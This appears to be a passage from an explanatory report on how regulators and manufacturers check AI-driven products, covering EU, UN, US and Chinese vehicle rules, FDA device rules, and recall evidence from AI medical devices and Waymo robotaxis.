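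Some failures leave no record because the device doesn't detect them. If a robot touches a glass door too gently to trigger its collision sensor, the log may show only a slightly slow journey. With the owners' permission, the manufacturer can have people review a random sample of recordings. The robot can also check its hashes and replay its reference inputs each night while charging, and a printed target on the charging dock would let it check its camera.

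### Periodic inspection of vehicles

Cars are unusual among these products because many countries require by law that each one be inspected every year or two. Regular inspections are well suited to finding unit faults that develop with age. However, they have traditionally concentrated on brakes, tyres, lights and emissions. In May 2026, EU Reporter noted that European Union rules did not require regular inspection of automatic emergency braking.

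On 2 December 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to add checks of driver-assistance systems, including emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, to vehicle inspections, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections*. Both institutions still have to adopt the deal formally, and countries will then have three years to put it into national law. Berliner Zeitung's *Kein jährlicher Tüv für ältere Autos* reports that checking whether a garage has carried out recall repairs remains optional for inspectors.

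The June drafts in the Council of the EU's *Annexes to the proposal for a Directive* (2026) show what an inspector might look for, although the final list may differ. The inspector examines the car and, where the manufacturer has made the data available, plugs a reader into its electronic interface. A system can fail the inspection because of missing or damaged parts, damaged wiring, a warning light, a stored fault, implausible operation, or an incorrect software version. The member states' draft for emergency braking and cruise control adds "obviously misaligned" sensors to the list.

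An inspector can easily see that a camera is hanging from its bracket, but not that it points half a degree to the side. A target board like those in car plants could reveal the smaller error, but using one takes space and time. IAMTS and CITA propose a less demanding solution, a mode in which the car reports the current state of its driver-assistance systems to an outside inspector. They also want better self-diagnosis and a check for damaged glass in front of the camera. The reporting mode and self-diagnosis depend on the manufacturer, and a car that has not detected a stone chip in the glass will report no fault.

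Access to manufacturers' data was contentious from the start. The Commission's proposal would require manufacturers to give national authorities technical information free of charge for test centres to use, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Roadworthiness package* (2026). Most ministers thought several points in the wider proposal failed to balance costs and benefits. The Council of the EU lists driver-assistance tests that need this data among the points they raised.

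Reading a car's software version can show that the car missed an update or has altered files, but it can't show a fault in the approved version.

Under the deal, cars over four years old must still be inspected at least once every two years. If faults arise at random times, a car will be driven with one for a year on average before an inspector can find it. Authorities will be able to require an extra safety assessment after a major accident, but a replaced windscreen or a knock in a car park won't count as a major accident.

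The number of faults such inspections would find is very uncertain. IAMTS and CITA cite a 2021 study that estimated how often lane keeping would develop faults that the car's own diagnosis misses. For the European Union in 2029, its middle estimate is 790,000 risk events, meaning situations with a raised risk rather than crashes, within a range of about 233,000 to 2.3 million. CITA took part in the study, and its members include companies that would be paid to do the extra inspections. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out ageing electrical parts, for which there was too little data, partly because cars don't detect those failures.

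## What regulators require manufacturers to check

Manufacturers could do most of the checks described so far voluntarily, but the law requires some of them. A legal rule can require someone to examine individual units, the design those units share, or the manufacturer's process for developing and building them, and vehicle law uses all three approaches. To find the glass door fault, an authority would have to test the shared model itself, or audit the manufacturer's own testing closely enough to notice that it was too narrow.

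### Conformity of production

In many countries, an authority has to approve a new type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. Under a 1958 treaty on vehicle rules, countries that apply the same UN regulation accept each other's approvals without repeating the tests. After approval, the manufacturer must show that the cars it builds match the approved type, a duty known as conformity of production. Schedule 1 of the current treaty text from the United Nations (2016) sets out the procedure.

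Before granting approval, the authority assesses whether the manufacturer adequately controls production. It can send its own inspectors or a designated testing organisation, or rely on an authority in another country that applies the same rules. It can also accept a certificate for ISO 9001, a general quality-management standard for organisations of any kind. The authority and the manufacturer then agree on a written control plan for each approval, with tests that the manufacturer must repeat at set intervals. The manufacturer must analyse the results for changes and keep them for an agreed period of up to ten years. If a sample fails, the manufacturer must test a further sample and correct the production problem.

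The authority reviews these controls at least once every three years, or more often depending on its risk assessment. An inspector can read the test records and pick units at random. On those units, "only physical tests shall be carried out", although UN regulations can allow simulations for the original approval. A simulation works from the design data, so it can't include a bolt that a worker left loose.

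Schedule 1 sets no fixed sample size. If 0.5% of the cars on a line had a misaligned camera, an inspector who tested five would have only about a 2.5% chance of finding one. A sample of five is more useful for checking the factory's own measurements. If the record gives a camera angle of 0.1 degrees and the inspector measures 0.6, that one car is enough to cast doubt on the station's measurements.

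These checks compare new cars with the approved type, so they miss any fault that the approved type also has. The authority tests the design itself mainly at approval, when it has to pick the version of the car that it expects to do worst. For brakes, that is usually the heaviest version. For a vision model, the authority can pick the version with the poorest camera, but it still won't know which light or road layout the model handles worst.

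If another country finds that approved cars don't meet the technical requirements, the manufacturer normally has three months to fix the problem before the approving authority must suspend or withdraw the approval. Other countries can ban sales in the meantime. For problems with production controls or paperwork, the period is six months.

### Driver assistance under Regulation 171

UN Regulation No 171, on driver-assistance systems, has applied since September 2024. Section 12 brings these systems under conformity of production. A control plan could therefore include checking the camera calibration and reading the software identification number.

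UNECE assesses the shared design by auditing the manufacturer's documents, running physical tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring cars in use. The regulation's wording shows which method suits which requirement. A system that "shall" do something must do it in every relevant test, while one that "shall aim to" do it may sometimes fail because of the circumstances. Some requirements begin "shall be designed to" because they are "more readily verified by assessing the design of the system" than by watching it drive.

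A system that starts manoeuvres itself must be designed to follow national traffic rules. A test drive can cover a few junctions, but not every rule in every country. Annex 3 therefore adds an audit, in which the manufacturer explains how the system works and how the company tested it. UNECE mentions analysing the control strategies as one way to assess a design. This method works well for rules a programmer wrote, but for a trained model the auditor has to look at the training data and test results instead.

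Section 7 covers monitoring, including yearly reports to the authority. The most serious category is a collision that happens while the system is switched on and either injures someone badly enough to need medical care or sets off an airbag or similar protection. "Switched on" includes standby, so a collision counts even if the system stopped steering a second earlier. If the system drifts out of its lane and the driver corrects it, the event does not belong in this category, however often this happens.

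GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposed amendment that would make manufacturers demonstrate their safety management system to the authority at least every three years.

### Automated driving under Regulation 185

UN Regulation No 185 covers cars that do all the driving in certain conditions. It applies from Level 3 automation upwards, where the driver can look away from the road but must take over when asked, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports.

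After that vote, the United Nations (2026) sent it to the treaty's members as a draft on 30 July. It will become a regulation and enter into force at the same time, around the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months. Individual countries can still choose not to apply it.

The regulation centres on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for the conditions it will drive in. It might claim, for example, that the car stops for pedestrians at night. The manufacturer would support this with simulations, track tests and road tests, and would have to explain why the simulated pedestrians are realistic enough. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers also need an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product, and their test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria.

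GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the regulation relies more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Individual cars still come under Schedule 1, like any others approved under the treaty.

It is less clear how much scenario coverage the regulation requires. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* describes the regulation as the first to make manufacturers prove that their tests cover the system's operating conditions, and claims that miles driven don't count as evidence. Foretellix sells software for this kind of testing, so it benefits from a strict reading. A safety case that left out half the operating conditions would be weak, but the co-chair's description suggests that authorities will have to judge how much coverage is enough.

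Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes the draft of a twin regulation for countries that don't use type approval. After sale, manufacturers would have to report critical events promptly, other significant events soon afterwards, and general trends periodically.

Manufacturers could also report warning signs that appear before any crash. The European Commission tested two, distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision, on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When one crash was compared with one stretch of normal driving, the distance measure rated the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, and time to collision did so about 83% of the time, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Because normal driving is so much more common than crashing, most alarms based on either measure would still be false. The data also come from human drivers,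 and automated cars may have different warning signs.

The regulation already needs more work. In autumn 2026, Britain pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no provision for assessing them. Japan raised the problem of cars in which a single AI model handles everything from detecting the road to choosing a path, because it is hard to determine why such a model made a decision or to reproduce a failure. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the deadline for final drafts of the next amendments.

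British officials have also suggested approving the driving system separately from the car, so that several car makers could use one approval. This would avoid repeating the same audit, but one faulty system could end up in several brands of car. The officials warn that legal responsibility could become unclear and that companies might withhold information.

The European Union has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to EUR-Lex, these also supplement tests with the manufacturer's documents because the systems are so complex. At first the EU approved such vehicles only in small series. This limit capped the number of cars that would carry a bad model, though it couldn't detect one. In 2026 the EU began lifting the limit, starting with automated valet parking. This first required extra safety requirements, according to EUR-Lex.

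### Software updates under Regulation 156

UN Regulation No 156 mainly covers the manufacturer's process for updating car software. The manufacturer must show the approval authority that it has a software update management system, and the resulting certificate lasts up to three years. The system must identify each software version and include data, such as a hash, for checking the files. It must also identify which cars an update suits and whether the update affects other systems or anything the authority approved. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer may need the authority's agreement before sending it.

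The car itself must also return to the previous software version or reach a safe state if an over-the-air update fails halfway.

Jeep withdrew an entertainment update that could disrupt the hybrid drive, which shows why a manufacturer has to consider an update's effects on other systems. An auditor under Regulation 156 could find that a manufacturer has no procedure for spotting such connections, but could easily miss one that its engineers had overlooked. The regulation also doesn't require the authority to measure how often a retrained model makes mistakes.

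Regulators have considered making compliance with Regulation 156 a condition of approval under Regulation 171. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* describes a proposal to drop that condition.

### Cars in the United States and China

American manufacturers certify their own cars. No authority approves a new type of car before sale, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and enforce its standards afterwards. Those standards cover many physical parts of a car, such as brakes and airbags, but include no general test of how well an automated system drives. A manufacturer can therefore certify every car without anyone outside the company having examined the model that drives it.

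The counterpart to Regulation 185, made under a treaty the United States has signed, could change this. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) states that each signatory should start adopting such a regulation into national law or explain in writing why it can't. For now, NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and management systems, and is taking comments until July 2027.

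NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, and its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend that requirement with changes. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include the miles driven with the system on. Ten crashes in a million miles is a hundred times the rate of ten crashes in 100 million miles, but the crash count is the same.

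China requires approval before sale and also requires production consistency, which resembles conformity of production. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator told makers of cars with driver assistance to keep production consistent with the approved product and to file software updates with the authorities before releasing them. Production consistency mainly concerns whether individual units match the approved product. The authorities learn from a filing that the shared software has changed, but not whether the new version drives better.

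On 30 July 2026, China published GB 44721:2026, a mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, where the car does the driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. A Chinese delegate said the national rules were based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions.

### Medical devices

Since 2 February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied a new quality rule to medical device manufacturers. The rule incorporates ISO 13485, the international quality-management standard for such devices. Manufacturers must validate each design on representative products and carry out planned checks on their products before release. If later inspection can't verify the result of a production step, they must validate the step itself. For example, pulling open a sterile package to test its seal would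 ruin the package, so the manufacturer first establishes which temperature and pressure reliably make a good seal.

FDA inspectors can now also see a company's internal audits and management reviews, which the old rule generally let companies withhold. This helps them find a manufacturer that knew about a weakness in its testing and did nothing. The quality rule sets no maximum error rate for a model that reads scans. FDA separately reviews the performance evidence for many devices before they are sold.

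An AI device creates a further problem because its manufacturer may want to retrain it every few months. American law lets FDA approve a plan for future changes. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. A manufacturer that stays within the plan can release an updated version without applying again.

Suppose a device looks for skin cancer in photos, and the plan allows retraining on photos from new cameras if the retrained model still detects at least 92% of cancers in a test set. Adding a new disease would fall outside the plan. If the test set contains 200 cancers, a measured 92% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so an updated model could pass with a true rate of 88%. A good plan would include more cancers in the test set or require a higher score, and would replace the test set regularly.

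### AI and machinery in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classes AI as "high-risk" in some products that already need an outside safety assessment, and in uses such as recruitment. The manufacturer of a high-risk system needs a quality management system, technical documents, and evidence of accuracy and robustness. The system then goes through a conformity assessment. In some cases the manufacturer can do this itself, and in others an independent organisation called a notified body examines the documents and can run its own tests if the manufacturer's are inadequate. Cars are largely exempt because they have their own approval rules.

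A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the manufacturer defined and documented beforehand are exempt, much as under an FDA plan. These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and has special rules for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A warehouse robot that learns when to stop for people could be an example. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a model whose weights stay fixed after training. A machine covered by these rules must stay within its defined task and space, and its manufacturer must consider how its behaviour might develop over its lifetime. Software safety systems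 must also record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year.

The manufacturer can't assess such a safety function alone, but it can choose whether the notified body examines a representative machine, approves the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examines every machine individually. Examining every machine adds little evidence about the model if the robots are identical and the model is fixed. It would be more useful if the robots had learned different things before delivery.

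| Rule | Individual units | Shared design or model | Manufacturer's process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Control-plan tests and random samples | Only compared with the approved type | Initial assessment and regular reviews |
| Regulation 171 | Through Schedule 1 | Track and road tests | Audit and monitoring |
| Regulation 185 | Through Schedule 1 | Safety case and tests | Audited safety management system |
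| Regulation 156 | Safe recovery from a failed update | Effect of updates on the approval | Update management system |
| US vehicle rules | Manufacturer's certification | No general test of automated driving | No approval before sale |
| Chinese vehicle rules | Production consistency | Approval and filed updates | Safety case for Levels 3 and 4 |
| FDA rules | Checks before release | Review before sale for many devices | Quality system inspections |
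| EU AI Act | No routine test of each unit | Documents and performance evidence | Quality management system |
| EU Machinery Regulation | One of three options | One of three options | One of three options |

### Can a process audit pass a bad model?

Regulators use process audits partly because they can't test everything themselves. No authority can drive 275 million miles before approving a car. A fixed list of tests also soon goes out of date, and engineers can prepare a model for the tests on it. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through an "AI management system", which would cover data, development, testing and changes. The proposal is attractive partly because authorities wouldn't need special AI tests for each product or a new approval for every model update.

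An audit can also reveal problems that a test drive can't. An auditor might find that engineers trained the model on scenes from the test set, or that they repeated a failed test until the model passed. Either finding would undermine the manufacturer's evidence for every unit.

But a manufacturer can follow a good procedure and still produce a bad model. Suppose the home robot's maker requires trained observers, signed records and 15,000 independent encounters with glass doors, but runs every test in a windowless laboratory, where the robot never encounters low sunlight. An auditor who only checks whether the company followed its procedure would find nothing wrong. An auditor who understood vision models might ask why no test used sunlight.

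Consumer Reports makes a related objection, arguing that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its car is safe enough. It also says that the proposed benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", needs objective criteria. Its survey suggests the public would like a direct test of behaviour. In December 2024, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" to check that automated cars detect and respond to things on the road as well as human drivers do, and another 20% somewhat supported it.

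Under mutual recognition, a manufacturer applies for a UN approval in only one country, and the other countries that apply the regulation must accept it. If the approving country's auditors miss a problem, the same model can go on sale in all of them.

An authority can improve an audit by running some tests itself, which the draft of Regulation 185's counterpart allows. If the auditor sent the home robot towards 30 new glass doors, the chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 5,000 encounters would be 0.6%. The auditor could instead check the manufacturer's 15,000 records by repeating 30 of the tests, chosen at random. If repeating a test always revealed a wrong record, the auditor would have a 96% chance of finding at least one if 10% of the records were wrong, and a 26% chance if 1% were.

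Repeating recorded tests can show whether the manufacturer reported them accurately, but it doesn't cover situations the manufacturer left out. So the auditor should also choose some new situations, preferably from complaints and field logs, and keep them secret until the day of the test.

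## What recalls and field failures show

In a recall, a manufacturer removes or corrects a product already in use. For a device that runs software, the correction is often an update. Recall records describe faults that every check before sale missed. American records are especially useful because the FDA keeps a public list of medical devices that use AI, and NHTSA publishes car manufacturers' accounts of their defects.

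### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, compared FDA's list of 950 AI-enabled devices with its recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 recalls, covering about 935,000 units. Another 44 recalls, covering about 756,000 units, concerned devices that worked with a delay or stopped working. Physical and biochemical hazards accounted for 27 recalls but only about 84,000 units.

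Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, the FDA decision that lets a company sell the device. That is about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because many AI devices had been cleared recently. For example, a device cleared in 2023 couldn't have had a recall in its third year by November 2024.

Lee and colleagues also estimated the share of devices that would go without a recall for a given time, using a method that accounts for devices with short histories. The share was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The risk of a first recall therefore does seem to be highest at the start, at about 3.4% in the first year, about 1.6% a year in the next two and less than 1% a year in the two after that.

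This looks like the early part of the bathtub curve, but burn-in would help only if weak parts caused the failures. If the devices failed because hospitals used them on patients and scanners that the developers hadn't tested, running each unit longer in the factory wouldn't reveal the problem.

A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives similar figures. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%). The median time from approval to recall was 458 days. Both studies started from FDA's list and must share most of their devices, so they are not independent. The US health department, which includes FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the figures from Lee and colleagues.

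### The link with clinical validation

Clinical validation means testing a device on patients, or on data from patients, before it goes on sale. It is the closest medical equivalent to testing a robot's model in different kinds of homes. The usual route to clearance doesn't require companies to test a device on new patients.

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.7. The raw figures from Ren and colleagues point the same way:

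| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Not done | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The threefold difference shrank when Ren and colleagues took other characteristics of the devices into account. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% risk of recall within a year if there was a clinical study, 4.9% if there was none and 5.4% if the information was missing. The estimated recall rate was 39% higher when the information was missing, with a 95% interval from 16% lower to 252% higher. The paper still describes missing information as one of the most significant factors. It counted a factor as raising the risk if the probability that it did so was at least 80%, a fairly loose standard. But the statistical method is designed to shrink weak effects, so the true difference could be larger than the estimate.

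Neither study shows that more validation would have prevented the recalls. Companies that validate their devices may also be more careful in other ways. The number of units in use could matter too. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. The analysis didn't adjust for sales, and a fault is more likely to be noticed in a device used by a thousand hospitals than in one used by three.

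A reported study may also reveal little about which patients it covered. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found clinical studies for 13 of the same 43 recalled devices, but details of the study's design for only four. A hospital can't tell from the other nine whether the company tested the model on patients like the hospital's.

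### What FDA's cause categories reveal

FDA's database gives a root cause for each recall. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) counts the causes of 162 recalls among 878 AI-enabled devices. The table groups these counts by the kind of fault each cause suggests.

| Probable kind of fault | FDA causes included | Recalls |
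|---|---|---|
| Shared design fault | Software design (68), device design (13), component design (1) | 82 (51%) |
| Manufacturing fault | Process control (11), process design (11), wrong or substandard materials (4) | 26 (16%) |
| Fault brought by a change | Changes to software (7), process (2), labelling (1) or supplier (1) | 11 (7%) |
| Labelling, use or legal problem | Labelling design (1), use error (2), radiation rules (1) | 4 (2%) |
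| Cause not established | Under investigation (37), other (2) | 39 (24%) |

At least half of these recalls therefore concerned something that every unit of the design shared. Manufacturing faults are harder to classify this way, because a badly designed process can affect every unit it produces, while a lapse in process control may affect only one afternoon's output.

FDA's list of 42 recall causes can't show how many recalls involved a trained model, because none of the causes refers to training data or a model. Suppose one skin cancer device crashes when a patient's name contains an accent, another converts millimetres wrongly, and a third misses tumours on dark skin because its training photos included too few examples of it. All three could be recorded as "software design", though only the third has a fault in what it learned. An ordinary software test could catch the first two faults,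 but the developer would have to test on a wider range of patients to catch the third.

The explanations of what caused a failure also come mainly from the manufacturers, who do the investigating, while FDA checks that their reasoning makes sense. A company that retrains a model until the error disappears may never learn exactly why the old one failed.

Chen and colleagues compared recalls of AI-enabled devices with 43,100 recalls of other devices cleared by the same route. Software design caused 42% of the AI recalls and 7% of the others. Process control and substandard materials together caused 8% of the AI recalls and 22% of the others. In the list used by Ren and colleagues, 664 of the 903 devices were software only and had no hardware to make badly, so the lower share of manufacturing problems does not show that AI companies run better factories.

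The devices that included hardware were recalled much more often than software alone (12.1% compared with 2.1%), which was the strongest association in the study. A recall of an AI-enabled scanner may have nothing to do with its AI, because connectors come loose, parts wear out, and a scanner also contains a lot of ordinary software.

FDA's separate recall cause "software manufacturing or software deployment" seems the closest match for a unit that left the factory with the wrong or a damaged file. It appears 111 times among the other devices' recalls and never among the AI ones. This is weak evidence that AI manufacturers avoid the problem, because the cause accounts for only 3% of the other devices' software-related recalls. At that rate, 75 software-related AI recalls would include none about 10% of the time by chance.

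Problem reports from users and manufacturers provide another way to classify failures. Ren and colleagues found that problems with how people used a device were more strongly linked to recalls than any other problem type. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such a report. A use problem can point to a shared fault, for instance when a clinic uses a model on a kind of patient missing from the model's training data. But the study recorded only whether a device had ever had such a report, so the report and the recall could concern different faults.

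### Waymo's recalls

Recall filings for cars describe the faulty behaviour, so car failures are easier to sort than medical ones. Waymo filed at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026.

| Filed | Cars | Behaviour | How it came to light | Check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains and gates | Collisions | Scenario tests with thin barriers |
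| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on before a stopped school bus had finished | Field monitoring and press reports | Regression test that runs until the bus leaves |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water but did not stop | One car in a flood | Scenario tests with floods on fast roads |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered motorway construction zones | Several cars on the same day | Scenario tests with closed ramps and lanes |
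| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed motorway lanes | Repeated incidents | Scenario tests with new kinds of closure |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | A collision | Scenario test in which the officer is briefly hidden |

All six are shared faults. The filings for the first four estimate that 100% of the cars had the defect.

**Chains and gates.** Waymo reported the defect to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). According to the report, NHTSA began investigating in May 2024 and asked Waymo about seven collisions with barriers such as chains and gates since December 2022. Waymo later told the agency about nine more. Nobody was hurt. Waymo was already working on the problem when the investigation began, and it had installed new software in every car by 26 December 2024. It decided on a recall more than four months later, to meet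 its reporting obligations.

Waymo's cars had a feature that made them move on if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The software update of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and this introduced a fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a school bus could now detect that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

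The old feature and the new prediction method might each have looked fine when tested alone. A regression test could have exposed the problem with combining them, but only if it kept running after the car stopped beside the bus. If the engineers ended each run at that point, both versions would pass.

A small trial group might also have missed the fault. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to it between 25 September and 14 November. With about 3,000 cars on the road, that is roughly one citation per 13,000 car-days. A hundred cars running the new version for a week would have had about a 5% chance of getting one. Waymo's own monitoring could detect more than the police did, and it found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to five miles an hour and then drove past the bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened its investigation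 on 17 October because of media reports.

Waymo installed a fix in all the cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the installation, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, is also examining incidents in Austin, Texas, in January 2026 and has not yet determined their cause.

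The fix may have removed one cause and left others. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

**Flooded roads.** On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists only this event, which led to a recall of 3,791 cars. Engineers knew that the other cars ran software with the same weakness, whereas after a brake failure in a single car they would first have asked whether others had the same bad part.

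As an immediate remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood, without changing the driving software. In the formula for the overall failure rate, this reduces how often the situation occurs, but not how often the car fails in it. A company can impose such restrictions within hours, whereas retraining and retesting a model takes much longer. But the restrictions work only as well as the company can predict where floods will be.

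**Construction zones.** In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past signs marking motorway ramps as closed in Phoenix, Arizona, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards.

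Such clusters are typical of a shared fault. When one car meets a situation that the software handles badly, the next car along will probably make the same mistake. A unit fault would instead cause repeated failures in one particular car, in different places. The 13 events are therefore much weaker evidence about how often the cars fail than 13 events in separate construction zones would be, but they are strong evidence that the fault is in something the cars share.

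Waymo updated the cars in June and resumed motorway trips. In November, California barred them from its motorways after three had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo stopped motorway driving nationwide and filed another recall. The recall covered the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall.

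Replaying the closures in Phoenix and the Bay Area would not have been a sufficient test, because the next closure may have different signs, cones or lighting. The second November recall involved a car that had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection. Something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. A test with the officer in plain view throughout would have missed this problem.

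Like FDA's categories, these filings can leave the cause of a fault unclear. In the first four, Waymo gave no cause in the space provided for it. The filing on the school bus fault explains a good deal elsewhere on the form, but the one on collisions with chains and gates attributes them to how the software either detected the object or responded to it. An outsider can't tell from that whether the mistake came from a trained model, a rule that a programmer wrote, or how the two worked together.

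### How a unit fault would look in a recall

A recall for misaligned cameras would be different. Suppose the manufacturer of the home robots discovers after sale that 50 of the 10,000 have a misaligned camera. If it kept no production records, it would have to recall all 10,000 and estimate that 0.5% had the defect. If its records showed that all 50 came from one fixture that had handled 400 robots, it could recall only those 400 and estimate that 12.5% of them had the defect.

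The remedy would also differ, because a technician would have to measure each of the 400 cameras and realign the crooked ones. The other 350 owners would have sent in a good robot unnecessarily. An update could correct the misalignment only if each robot could measure its own error. The camera station at the end of the line should have caught the fault.

### What recall counts leave out

The number of units in a recall is a poor measure of how serious a software fault is. Waymo's recalls grew from 1,212 cars to 4,488 largely because its fleet grew, and since the cars share software, a rare fault leads to a recall of as many cars as a common one. To compare the faults, an outsider would need to know how many school buses, floods and construction zones the cars had encountered without incident, and the filings don't include those numbers.

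Recall counts also depend on what a company decides to call a recall. Many manufacturers can correct a fault in a routine update, and Lee and colleagues left out medical software updates that weren't labelled as recalls. Waymo's recall involving chains and gates would have been missing from a count made in early 2025, even though the company had already fixed the problem in every car.

Some companies can also notice failures much more easily than others. Waymo owns its cars, records their journeys and operates them on public streets, where police officers and school staff can see what they do. The maker of a talking toy may see far less. A company may have few recalls because its product is safer, or because it knows less about how the product behaves.

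The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody publishes a count of the faults that inspection stopped. Suppose a manufacturer's products develop 90 unit faults and 10 shared faults over several years. Its factory checks catch 95% of the unit faults, and its release tests catch 20% of the shared ones. On average, 4.5 unit faults and 8 shared faults reach customers, so shared faults make up 64% of faults in the field but only 10% of the original total. Someone reading a recall database would think unit inspection was almost irrelevant, although it had stopped about 85 faults.
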